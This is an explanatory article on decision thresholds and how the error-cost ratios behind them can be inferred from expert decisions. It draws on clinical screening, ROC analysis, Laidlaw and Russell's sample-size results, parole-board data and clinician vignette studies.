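# Recovering the Error Costs Implied by Expert Decisions and Using Them to Set Classifier Thresholds

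## How do the costs of two kinds of error determine a decision threshold?

A clinician examining a patient with a swollen, painful leg may suspect deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. Anticoagulant drugs prevent most of these deaths, but they also cause bleeding, which is occasionally fatal. If the examination and first tests leave doubt, the clinician must still decide whether to treat. Treating a patient who has no clot is a false positive, or false alarm, while sending home a patient who has one is a false negative, or missed case. A clinician who treats more readily will miss fewer clots but expose more patients without clots to the risk of bleeding.

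Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, handles this problem with a decision threshold. The decision-maker acts when the probability of the condition is above the threshold. The right threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. The same is true for a bank deciding whether to refuse a loan, and for a classifier, a computer program that sorts cases into two groups. Experts rarely state how they weigh the two errors, but because the weights determine the threshold, anyone who can find an expert's threshold can work out the weights and could then build them into an automated system. Researchers call the first step, working out the weights, inverse decision theory. It relies on the ordinary, forward theory, which needs only a little algebra.

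### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition, C_FN the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. "Cost" covers any kind of harm, including death, pain and wasted time. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Treatment is then a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost (the average over many such patients) is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of withholding treatment is p × C_FN. Treating is the better choice when

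p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / (1 + cost ratio).

The cost ratio is C_FN divided by C_FP, the number of false positives that are as bad as one false negative.

Suppose a false positive costs 1 unit, a miss costs 9, and 100 patients each have a 10% risk. Treating all of them produces 90 false positives, which cost 90 units. Treating none produces 10 misses, which also cost 90 units. The two policies cost the same because the patients' risk equals the decision threshold, 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At a 20% risk, treating everyone would cost 80 units and treating no one would cost 180.

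| Cost ratio | Decision threshold | Ill and healthy among 100 patients at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 and 50 |
| 4 | 20% | 20 and 80 |
| 9 | 10% | 10 and 90 |
| 19 | 5% | 5 and 95 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 and 99 |

The formula has no term for how common the condition is. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, illustrates this with imaginary cancer patients and a cost ratio of 4. The cancer is present in 26% of the women and 22% of the men, yet the best policy for both sexes is to treat anyone whose risk exceeds 20%. That policy misses 22% of the cancers in women and 43% of those in men, because a larger share of the men's cancers occur in patients who looked low-risk. Equalising the miss rates would mean treating some men below the threshold or leaving some women above it untreated, and either change would do those patients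 more harm than good. Different thresholds are right if the costs differ between the sexes, for instance if the cancer is more aggressive in women.

### From four costs to one ratio

Even correct decisions usually have a cost. For example, a patient with a clot who gets the right drug may still die. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works through the thrombosis case with short-term death rates as the only cost. A patient with a clot has a 10% chance of dying without treatment and a 2% chance with it. A patient without a clot has a 1% chance of dying from the treatment and no chance of dying without it. Treatment therefore lowers the first patient's risk by 8 percentage points and raises the second patient's by 1. The ratio of these two differences is 8, so the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%.

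With all four outcomes in play, where C_TP is the cost of rightly acting and C_TN the cost of rightly holding back, the same comparison of expected costs gives

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)].

The threshold depends on the costs only through the ratio of these two differences. So the "cost of a false negative" in the simple formula is the extra harm of missing an ill patient compared with treating that same patient. Using the raw 10% death rate in Habbema's example would have given a ratio of 10 and a threshold of about 9%.

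Elkan (2001) argues in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a table of four costs has a single degree of freedom as far as decisions are concerned. Multiplying every entry by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every entry, leaves the best decisions unchanged. Elkan requires only that each error cost more than the corresponding correct decision. If this holds for only one of the two errors, the same action is best for every case and there is no threshold to find.

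The four entries in a cost table need a common baseline, and people get this wrong. Elkan's example is a table published with a well-known set of German credit data. It assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is. The 1 is a forgone profit, measured from a different baseline than the 5. This mistake happens to leave the ratio of the two error costs at 5. If the bank also entered the profit on good loans as a gain of 1, it would count that profit twice and the ratio would fall to 2.5.

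### Treating, testing and waiting

This reasoning entered medicine through two papers by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Their 1975 model uses utilities, which are costs with the sign reversed. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the model's benefit B as the difference treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and the harm H as the difference it makes to one who does not. The treatment threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B/H is equivalent to the cost ratio.

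*A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) lists the model's strong simplifying assumptions: the patient has one illness or none, an effective treatment exists, and its benefit and harm are finite and known well enough to compare. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the model requires the value of each outcome to stay the same whatever the probability of disease. This assumption fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second clot. In such cases, they treat the underlying condition as certain and set the threshold on the risk of the event instead. When patients weigh the event and the side effects equally, that threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. For example, a drug that seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of events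 would be worth taking if the risk of the event without treatment exceeded 2.5%.

Clinicians can often order another test before deciding. For these cases, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) replaces the single threshold with two. The clinician should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the test is worth its risks, and the clinician should use its result to decide whether to treat.

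Suppose, using Habbema's numbers, that venography, an X-ray of the veins, identifies clots without error but kills 0.2% of patients. It is better than doing nothing when the 8-point benefit of treatment, multiplied by the probability of a clot, p, exceeds 0.2 points, which happens above p = 2.5%. It is better than treating everyone when the 1-point harm to healthy patients, multiplied by 1 − p, exceeds 0.2 points, which holds up to p = 80%. The single 11.1% threshold is therefore replaced by a range from 2.5% to 80% in which testing is the best option. A doctor who orders venography at a 5% risk is acting sensibly on a benefit-to-harm ratio of 8, but an observer who mistook the test for treatment would infer a ratio of 19 or more.

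### Calibration

All of this assumes that p is right. Classifiers produce scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but may not be. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 80% turn out to have the condition. Many classifiers are not calibrated. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) note in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident and that boosted trees, another common type of model, tend to be underconfident.

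They also prove that, if the scores are all the decision-maker has, the best policy is to replace each score with the frequency observed at that score and then apply the ordinary cost-based threshold. Moving the threshold instead works equally well, provided that higher scores never go with lower observed frequencies. Suppose a model's low scores are all twice the true risk, and the cost ratio is 9. The right cut-off on the model's scale is then 20%. A hospital that kept it at 10% would treat patients scoring 15%, whose true risk is 7.5%. On average, treating each of these patients would cost a quarter of a false positive more than not treating them.

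Calibrated probabilities are right on average among people with the same score, but not necessarily for each person. A group scored at 10% might consist half of patients at 2% and half of patients at 18%. With a cost ratio of 9, treating only the second half would cut the expected cost from 0.9 to 0.5 units per patient, but both halves have the same score, so separating them takes a better model rather than a different threshold. Calibration is still convenient when costs change, because users can adapt by adjusting the decision rule, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out.

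### The ROC curve and its best point

Radiologists do not usually attach a probability to each scan they read, so an observer sees only how often they call a scan positive and how often they are right. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate, which is the share of ill patients whom the reader calls positive, against the false positive rate, which is the share of healthy patients whom the reader calls positive. Each threshold produces one pair of rates, called the operating point. Loosening the threshold raises both rates, and the points for all possible thresholds trace out the curve. A reader with better diagnostic accuracy, meaning a better ability to separate ill from healthy patients at any threshold, has a curve that lies higher and further to the left.

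Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, gives two hypothetical sets of test results for 1,200 patients, 200 of them ill. One test finds 140 of the ill patients and raises 100 false alarms, for a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The other finds 80 and raises 40 false alarms, for rates of 40% and 4%. Both are correct in 87% of cases. Metz notes that the two results could lie on the same ROC curve, in which case they differ only in threshold. Moving from the stricter to the laxer threshold finds 60 more ill patients but raises 60 more false alarms. The two thresholds are therefore equally good if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, but the laxer one is much better if a miss is four times as bad.

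The general condition follows from the same trade. Lowering the threshold slightly raises the true positive rate by a small amount, which saves that amount × prevalence × C_FN. It also raises the false positive rate, which costs that increase × (1 − prevalence) × C_FP. The best operating point is where the two balance:

slope of the ROC curve = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] / cost ratio.

Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, derived this condition from the costs of all four outcomes. The example has five healthy patients for each ill one, so at a cost ratio of 1 the formula gives a target slope of 5. The line joining the two points has the same slope (0.30/0.06 = 5), which is why they tie. At a cost ratio of 4 the target slope is 1.25, which is found where the curve is flatter, further up and to the right.

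Prevalence changes the best slope on the ROC curve but, as found earlier, not the risk threshold. The slope at any point is the frequency of that score among ill patients divided by its frequency among healthy ones. Multiplying the slope by the odds of illness in the population gives the odds of illness at that score, and at the best point those odds are always 1 to the cost ratio. With a ratio of 9, the best slope is 1 when 10% of patients are ill and 11 when 1% are. The operating point moves a long way, but a patient at the threshold has a 10% risk in both settings.

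*Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses the slope condition to set cut-offs for liver stiffness, a measure of scarring, in six scenarios. A more common shortcut is the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of true positive rate and true negative rate. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this method implies a cost ratio that depends on how common the disease is. Using the index amounts to counting a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm when 25% of patients are ill, and as a third as bad when 75% are. Few doctors would change how they weigh the two errors in this way because they had moved to another clinic. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* makes the more general point that data on predictors and disease cannot determine an optimal threshold by themselves, because the choice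 should reflect harms and benefits.

### Running the rule backwards

Smits also observes that any cut-off in use is optimal for some cost ratio, whether or not anyone had one in mind. Solving the threshold formula for the ratio gives

cost ratio = (1 − threshold) / threshold.

A doctor who starts treating at a 20% risk acts as if one miss were as bad as 4 false alarms. Starting at 5% implies that a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms. Metz and colleagues similarly wrote in 1976 that routine decisions imply routine value judgments. Inferring these ratios from a threshold assumes that the decision-maker was trying to minimise expected cost and judged the probabilities correctly.

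Bakalar and colleagues apply the reversed formula to their imaginary cancer patients. Suppose a hospital treats women down to the group with a 25% risk and men down to the group with a risk of one in six. The recovered cost ratios are 3 for women and 5 for men, so the hospital is acting as if a missed cancer were worse in a man. It may believe that, or it may be overestimating men's risk. Each ratio is also only the low end of a range that fits the hospital's decisions. The next group of women, whom the hospital leaves untreated, has a risk of one in six, so any ratio between 3 and 5 fits its decisions about women. The next group of men, also untreated, has a 10% risk, so any ratio between 5 and 9 fits its decisions about men.

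A small error in the threshold changes the recovered cost ratio most when the threshold is low. Mistaking a threshold of 50% for 51% barely changes the ratio, but a threshold of 2% implies a ratio of 49 and a threshold of 1% implies 99.

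## When can a cost ratio be inferred from decisions?

Converting a threshold into a cost ratio takes one line of algebra, but an analyst can't observe the threshold directly, only the cases and which of them the expert acted on. Whether these decisions are enough to recover the cost ratio depends on which cases the expert faced and how much the analyst knows about them.

### The costs that would justify cervical screening practice

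The term "inverse decision theory" comes from work by Swartz, Cox and colleagues on screening for precancerous lesions of the cervix. In *Inverse decision theory* (2006), they point out that medical researchers can often estimate how common a disease is and how accurate the tests are, but struggle to quantify the losses, especially when these combine patients' health with money. They therefore took a widely accepted treatment strategy as given and worked out which losses would make it the best available.

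Under standard practice, every woman had a Pap smear, in which a laboratory examines cells from the cervix. A positive smear led to a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification), a positive colposcopy to a biopsy, and a positive biopsy to treatment. Comparing the expected cost of standard practice with that of each rival strategy gives a linear inequality in the costs, and the costs that satisfy all of these inequalities form a region. *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, a conference abstract by the same group (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2004), gives some of the numbers.

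One alternative strategy is to treat every woman with a positive colposcopy without doing a biopsy. Suppose, as a simplification, that a biopsy costs b and makes no errors, that treating a healthy woman costs L more than leaving her alone, and that a share f of the women with positive colposcopies are healthy. The biopsy costs b for every woman and saves L for each healthy one, so it is worth doing when f × L > b. Using test accuracies from the literature and from a sample of 624 women, Swartz and colleagues put the break-even point at L = 1.4 × b. A health system that insists on the biopsy is therefore acting as if needless treatment were at least 1.4 times as bad as a biopsy. This comparison gives only a lower bound, so the ratio could be 2 or 20.

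The group also found a lower bound of 0.0862 on what they call the C/B ratio. If C is the net cost of treating a healthy woman and B is the net benefit of treating an ill one, the cost ratio is at most 11.6 and the threshold is at least 7.9%. This bound rules out a cost ratio of 20 but is consistent with both 11 and 6. The range is wide because a protocol sorts women into only a few groups by test result, and many cost ratios lead to the same treatment for every group.

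These inferences assume that standard practice is optimal. The 2006 paper reported evidence supporting the standard of care, but the same five researchers concluded in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007) that it was "probably not optimal" and that a biopsy for every woman with a positive Pap smear would be better. They therefore describe two uses for the method. If the practice is optimal, the region gives information about the real costs. If it is not, the region contains the costs that someone would have to accept to defend the practice, and we can ask whether any of them are reasonable. A protocol can also survive out of habit, in which case the costs that the method recovers may not be ones that anybody holds.

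### Finding the switch

An analyst can learn more from individual decisions than from a protocol, because patients' risks vary more finely than test results. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) works out how many decisions the analyst needs. Its running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

The costs of the two errors are rescaled to add up to 1, so a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. The decision threshold is then also c.

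Now suppose the analyst knows each patient's probability of a heart attack and ranks the patients by risk. If the doctor minimises expected cost, the doctor treated every patient above c and none below it. The analyst can therefore estimate the doctor's preferences by finding the risk at which treatment begins. If the riskiest untreated patient had an 8% risk and the least risky treated patient an 11% risk, then c lies between 8% and 11%, and the cost ratio lies between 8.1 and 11.5. The other patients do not narrow this range.

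The number of decisions that guarantees a good estimate is

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

Here m is the number of decisions, ε is the precision, meaning the largest acceptable distance between the estimate and the true c, and δ is the acceptable probability of missing that precision, so 95% confidence means δ = 0.05. The term p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. At least a share p_c × ε of all cases must have risks within ε above c, and at least the same share must have risks within ε below it. If every risk from 0 to 1 were equally common, p_c would be 1.

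For a precision of 0.02, 95% confidence and a density of 0.5, the analyst needs about 369 decisions, because the numerator is ln(40), or 3.69, and the denominator is 0.01.

The estimate is close enough if the sample contains at least one case from the narrow band just above c and one from the band just below it, because the switch must then lie between those two cases. In this example, each band holds 1% of cases. The chance that all 369 cases miss a given band is 0.99 to the power 369, or about 2.5%, so the chance of missing at least one band is at most about 5%. The same reasoning gives the other rows below.

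| Precision (ε) | Density (p_c) | Share of cases in each band | Decisions needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 1% | 369 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 738 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 1,476 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 3,689 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 2.5% | 148 |

With a precision of 0.02, the cost ratio is between 0.92 and 1.08 around a threshold of 50%, but anywhere from 13 to 32 around a threshold of 5%, which is more typical of a dangerous condition. Narrowing that range to between 17 and 21 requires a precision of 0.005, which raises the number of decisions needed to 1,476 at the same density. But an emergency department sees many low-risk patients, so the density around 5% could be well above 0.5. With a density of 5, the same precision would require only 148 decisions.

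Laidlaw and Russell also prove a minimum number of decisions that any method needs. For the inputs in the first row, any method that uses 28 or fewer decisions will miss the target too often in at least one possible decision problem. The gap between 28 and 369 is large, but both figures grow at the same rate as the precision becomes finer or the cases near the threshold become rarer, so no method can improve on that rate.

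This limit applies to an analyst who takes cases as they come, and an analyst who could choose them would need far fewer. Each well-chosen case can halve the remaining range, so five would place a perfectly consistent doctor's threshold within a range of about 3 percentage points. The drawback is that people may respond differently to a risk described to them than to one they meet in practice, an objection Laidlaw and Russell raise against asking people questions in general.

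### Why obvious cases reveal nothing

A doctor with a cost ratio of 1 and one with a ratio of 99 will both treat a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and send home a patient who certainly is not. If all their patients were like this, they would always make the same decisions. They differ only over patients whose risk is between 1% and 50%.

A caseload with no uncertainty has no cases near the threshold, so p_c in the formula is zero and no number of decisions is enough to infer c. Laidlaw and Russell prove separately that when every probability is 0 or 1, any method of estimating c has some value of c for which it will be off by a substantial amount at least half the time, however large the sample.

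Their other examples come from outside medicine. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test, so we can't infer from that traveller's release how a government weighs public health against freedom of movement. We can infer something from its decision about a traveller who has some of the symptoms and no test result. Similarly, we can learn more about how a court weighs convicting the innocent against freeing the guilty from a verdict on circumstantial evidence than from one that follows a confession and irrefutable proof.

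Each decision also puts a bound on the cost ratio. Treating a patient at 15% risk implies a threshold of at most 15%, and so a ratio of at least 5.7. Withholding treatment at 5% implies a ratio of at most 19. Treating at 99% implies only that the ratio is at least 0.01, which rules out almost no plausible values. A hospital's records could therefore give a poor estimate even if there were a million of them, if nearly all were of this last kind.

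In Laidlaw and Russell's setting, the cost ratio can be inferred because some information is hidden from the decision-maker. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour over time, mostly studied agents who could see their whole situation. Researchers who allowed for hidden information thought it made an already hard problem harder. Laidlaw and Russell's setting is much simpler, since there are only two possible actions and decisions don't affect later ones.

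### Experts who ignore some of the evidence

Real decisions rarely switch at a single risk threshold. A doctor may treat a patient at 12% risk and send another home at 60%, and no value of c fits both decisions. Laidlaw and Russell explain such patterns as the result of a doctor setting the threshold correctly but using only part of the evidence.

In the easier version of this model, the analyst knows which part of the record the expert uses. Suppose an emergency doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, which suggest that a patient has a 5% risk of a heart attack. The patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, raises that risk to 60%, but the doctor sends the patient home. An analyst who used the full record would infer a threshold above 60% and conclude that the doctor thinks false alarms are worse than misses. An analyst who calculated the risk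 from blood pressure and heart rate would infer only that the threshold is above 5%, which is consistent with a cost ratio of 9, where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

On this second scale the decisions again switch at c, and the formula for m still holds, with the density measured on the new scale. The proof requires that raising c can change decisions only from treating to not treating. Any rule that compares a score with a cut-off satisfies this condition.

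Usually the analyst does not know what the doctor ignored and has to infer the evidence and the threshold together, which takes more data. The number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so doubling the precision can require four times as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell show that this increase is unavoidable in some cases. The number needed also rises with the variety of rules the doctor might be using, but if the doctor relies on just a few items, the length of the medical record matters little. The part of the requirement that depends on this variety grows in proportion to the number of items used but only with the logarithm of the number available, so going from 100 available items to 1,000 multiplies it by about 1.5.

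Sometimes even unlimited data would not reveal the cost ratio. Laidlaw and Russell construct a population in which two measurements are always either both positive or both negative. One decision-maker looks only at the first measurement and has a threshold of 0.4. Another looks only at the second and has a threshold of 0.6. Both act exactly when their measurement is positive, so they make the same decision in every case. But their cost ratios are 1.5 and 0.67, so they disagree about which error is worse. To exclude such cases, the theorem requires a smoothness condition. Roughly, when the threshold shifts a little, a rule based on one set of evidence cannot suddenly diverge from rules based on another. It is not obvious how an analyst would check this for a real doctor, whose sources of evidence are often strongly correlated.

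Assuming only that experts are nearly optimal is too weak to recover the cost ratio c. A doctor with a cost ratio of 9 should treat patients whose risk is above 10%. Leaving a patient with a 12% risk untreated has an expected cost of 1.08 false positives, compared with 0.88 for treating, a difference of only 0.2. The doctor would therefore be nearly optimal even with a threshold of 12%, but the ratio recovered from those decisions would be 7.3. If patients near the threshold are rare, even a large shift in the threshold raises the average cost only slightly, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that in such cases no amount of data can determine c. Their own models avoid this problem by assuming that experts make the best possible use of whatever evidence they use. This is a strong assumption, and it rules out the occasional mistakes a tired doctor might make.

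### What the analyst has to know already

All of these theorems assume that the analyst knows the true probability of the condition in each case, given the evidence. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice. An analyst can estimate the probabilities from data on outcomes, but any error in the estimates carries over into the recovered threshold. The theorems also assume that the expert minimises expected cost, which people often do not do. Prospect theory, for instance, models people as weighing gains and losses differently and distorting probabilities. Laidlaw and Russell leave the theory's implications to later work.

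The costs also have to be the same for every case. When they might differ between groups, such as patients with and without health insurance, Laidlaw and Russell suggest a separate estimate for each group. Each estimate then needs its own few hundred decisions. If the thresholds differ, the doctor may be treating one group unfairly.

Most importantly, the expert must judge the probabilities correctly, at least for the evidence that he or she uses. Clinicians often misjudge them, and a little algebra shows what happens to the cost ratio when they do. The odds of a heart attack are the probability that the patient is having one divided by the probability that the patient is not. A doctor with accurate beliefs treats when

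odds × cost ratio > 1.

Suppose another doctor overestimates the odds by a factor k in every case. This doctor treats when

k × odds × cost ratio > 1.

If a doctor overestimates the odds by a factor of k, an analyst who assumes accurate beliefs will recover k times the true cost ratio. A recovered ratio of 18 could come from a doctor who judges risk accurately and thinks a miss is 18 times as bad as a false alarm, from one who doubles the odds and thinks a miss is 9 times as bad, or from one who overestimates the odds 18-fold and thinks the two errors are equally bad. These three doctors would treat the same patients, so a larger sample of their decisions would not distinguish them.

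### Inferring beliefs instead of costs

Other researchers have used decisions to recover beliefs. Statisticians often want an expert's prior, the probability the expert gives an event before seeing new data, but many experts struggle to express their views as probabilities. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making*, propose inferring the prior from decisions the expert has made at work to prevent the event. Such decisions have real consequences, unlike answers to hypothetical questions.

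In the parole example, the event is a released prisoner committing another crime, and the preventive decision is to refuse release. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 9,580 first hearings before the New York State Parole Board, which refused parole in 6,962 of them. The model used characteristics such as age, ethnicity, offence and sentence, and it correctly predicted about 80% of the decisions held back for testing. Always guessing "refused" would have been right about 73% of the time.

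Falconer and colleagues then treat the modelled probability that the board refuses parole as an approximation of the board's own probability that the prisoner will reoffend. The resulting distribution has a mean of 22% for a 34-year-old man convicted of burglary and 99.4% for a 29-year-old man convicted of driving under the influence.

No parole board was probably ever 99.4% sure of that. The board might have put the man's risk at 30% and used a threshold of 20%, because it considered releasing a reoffender four times as bad as detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble. It would then refuse parole to every prisoner like him, and a good model would predict the refusal with near certainty. The method does not account for such costs. If a board followed a threshold rule exactly and the model had all of the board's information, the modelled probabilities would all be 0 or 1, whatever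 the board believed.

The parole model can give probabilities between 0 and 1 simply because it lacks some of the board's information, such as a case worker's report that the board reads but the data omit. A person who follows a fixed rule appears to choose at random to an observer who lacks some of that person's information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences, explains how economists who study choices over time build this into their models. The spread in the parole model's probabilities may therefore reflect the analysts' uncertainty more than the board's.

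How to interpret the effect of ethnicity in the parole data depends on which quantity the analyst holds fixed. When Falconer and colleagues changed only a prisoner's ethnicity in the model, the inferred belief about reoffending changed clearly, though they caution that ethnicity may stand in for something else, such as socioeconomic status. An analyst who followed Laidlaw and Russell would instead start from each prisoner's true risk of reoffending and might infer a different threshold for each group from the same pattern. The decisions could mean that the board misjudges some prisoners' risk, as in the first analysis, or that it cares less about detaining some of them needlessly, as in the second.

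More general models lead to the same conclusion. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that beliefs and utilities affect choices only through expected utility, where they are multiplied together, so choices under uncertainty provide little information about each one separately. Rawat and Rust describe a related problem, shared by economics and machine learning, in which many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour.

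Researchers get around this by fixing one of the two quantities or by collecting another kind of data. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) assumes that the reward for a correct choice is known and recovers people's beliefs from experiments in which they chose between two cages. That assumption is reasonable in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the reward, but nobody sets a parole board's costs in this way. Separating the board's costs from its beliefs would require data besides its decisions. The board could write down its estimate of each prisoner's risk, or it could rank lotteries over the possible outcomes, as *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) requires of a decision-maker.

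## What thresholds do clinicians reveal when given written cases?

Researchers usually study clinicians' thresholds with vignettes, short written cases that end by asking the clinician what to do. Because researchers write the cases, they can decide how likely each patient is to be ill, which removes much of the guesswork about probabilities. They can also show the same patient to hundreds of clinicians.

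### Bracketing a threshold

Eisenberg and Hershey (1983), in *Derived thresholds*, gave clinicians information about a case one piece at a time. Each new finding changed the probability of disease, and after each one the clinician decided whether to act. The threshold had to lie between the probability at the last "no" and the probability at the first "yes". For example, a doctor who declines to treat at 25% and then treats at 45% has a threshold between those two values, which implies a cost ratio between 1.2 and 3.

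Researchers then had to combine many such brackets into one estimate for a group. The original method found the probability range that contained the largest number of clinicians' thresholds, but it gave no way to test whether two groups differed. *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions* (Young, Eisenberg and colleagues, 1986) proposed averaging the brackets' midpoints instead, with or without weights, to allow standard statistical tests.

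The method used to combine doctors' thresholds can change the implied cost ratio. Suppose three doctors have brackets of 10–20%, 15–45% and 10–50%. All three brackets overlap between 15% and 20%, which implies a cost ratio between 4 and 5.7. The midpoints average 25%, which implies a ratio of 3. Averaging can also mislead when doctors disagree strongly. Two doctors with thresholds of 5% and 35% have an average threshold of 20%, which implies a ratio of 4. Their individual ratios are 19 and 1.9, which average more than 10.

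### Fitting a curve

Most later studies fit a curve to the decisions of a whole group. Plasencia, Alderman and colleagues (1992), in *A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds and Its Application*, did this with logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes. If P is the share of clinicians who act and p is the probability of disease, the model is

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × p.

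The computer finds the values of a and b that best fit the decisions. The group's threshold is the probability at which half of the clinicians act. At that point the left-hand side is zero, so the threshold is −a/b.

Suppose the fit gives a = −3 and b = 10. The threshold is then 30%, and the curve predicts these decisions:

| Probability of disease | Share of clinicians who treat |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
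| 20% | 27% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 50% | 88% |

A threshold of 30% implies a cost ratio of 2.3. On the curve, a quarter of the clinicians treat at 19% and three quarters at 41%. If each clinician follows a fixed threshold, the middle half have cost ratios between 1.4 and 4.3. But the same curve would fit identical clinicians who all waver around 30%. A researcher needs several decisions from each clinician to tell these two groups apart.

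The halfway point may also differ from every clinician's own threshold. If half of a group has a threshold of 5% and the other half a threshold of 50%, exactly half will treat at any probability in between, so the fitted threshold will fall somewhere between the two.

Plasencia and colleagues tried the method on 127 real patients who had taken a treadmill exercise test at two hospitals. Half of the physicians diagnosed coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, as possible or definite when its probability was 54% (confidence interval 43% to 70%). A quarter did so at 24% and three quarters at 82%. Physicians' diagnoses also depended on whether the patient smoked and had a positive treadmill test, even after the analysis adjusted for the probability of disease, so a single probability threshold did not fully explain their decisions.

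### Five conditions and two countries

Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, combined the curve with vignettes. They showed 200 clinicians web-based cases of five conditions common in primary care and varied the probability of disease at random. For each case, the clinician could rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. These choices give two curves. The test threshold is the probability at which half the clinicians stop ruling the disease out, and the treatment threshold is the probability at which half rule it in without further tests.

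The study compared physicians in the United States and Switzerland. Acute coronary syndrome, in the second row, covers heart attacks and related emergencies in which blood flow to the heart suddenly falls.

| Condition | Test threshold, US and Swiss | Treatment threshold, US and Swiss |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 4.5% and 32% (p < 0.001) | 55% and 68% (p = 0.11) |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 3.8% and 0.7% (p = 0.107) | 76% and 58% (p = 0.005) |
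| Pneumonia | Tended to be higher in the US | 48% and 64% (p = 0.076) |
| Deep vein thrombosis | Not interpretable | Not interpretable |
| Urinary tract infection | Not interpretable | Not interpretable |

The p-values show how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Only two differences are clear. Swiss physicians needed a much higher probability of influenza before testing for it, and US physicians needed a higher probability of a coronary syndrome before treating it without further tests. Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between the two healthcare systems may explain this. In both countries, physicians wanted a test over a wider range of probabilities for coronary syndromes than for influenza, which makes sense because mistakes about the heart are more serious. Ebell and colleagues suspect that poor wording spoiled the thrombosis and urinary infection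 cases.

The simple cost-ratio formula doesn't fit these treatment thresholds because the physicians could order a test before treating, which raises the treatment threshold, as in the earlier venography example. For the US threshold of 76% for coronary syndromes, the formula would give a ratio of 0.32, as if missing a heart attack were about a third as bad as a false alarm.

The two thresholds together can give a rough cost ratio. Assume again that the test makes no errors and does the same harm to everyone. That harm equals the test threshold times the benefit of treatment, and also (1 − treatment threshold) times the harm of needless treatment, so

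cost ratio = (1 − treatment threshold) / test threshold.

For coronary syndromes, this ratio is 6.3 for the US physicians and 60 for the Swiss. For influenza, it is 10 for the US physicians and 1 for the Swiss. The Swiss figure of 60 is uncertain because it comes from dividing by a test threshold of 0.7%, which the study could not clearly distinguish from the US threshold of 3.8%. With the US threshold, the Swiss ratio would be 11.

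The ratios also depend on the assumption that the test is perfect. If an influenza test detects 70% of infections and is negative for 95% of uninfected patients, the ratios become about 2.4 for the US physicians and 0.8 for the Swiss. Estimating a cost ratio from a three-option vignette therefore also requires knowing how accurate the clinicians believed the test to be.

### When testing means an office visit

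The accuracy figures in that calculation come from *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (Cai, Ebell and colleagues, 2022), which applied the same method to remote consultations. In the study, 202 US clinicians read vignettes about a 35-year-old woman who had fallen ill a day earlier. They could recommend treating the symptoms at home, ask her to come to the office, or diagnose influenza and start treatment over the phone. The test threshold was 24% and the treatment threshold was 63%.

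In the 2015 study, going above the test threshold meant only ordering a test in the office. Here it meant an extra appointment, which Cai and colleagues think explains why the test threshold was so much higher. But if the appointment were simply a more burdensome test, clinicians should also have been more willing to treat without it, and the treatment threshold was no lower than in the 2015 study. The clinicians may have expected more from a visit than from a rapid test, or the two samples may have differed in how they weighed the errors.

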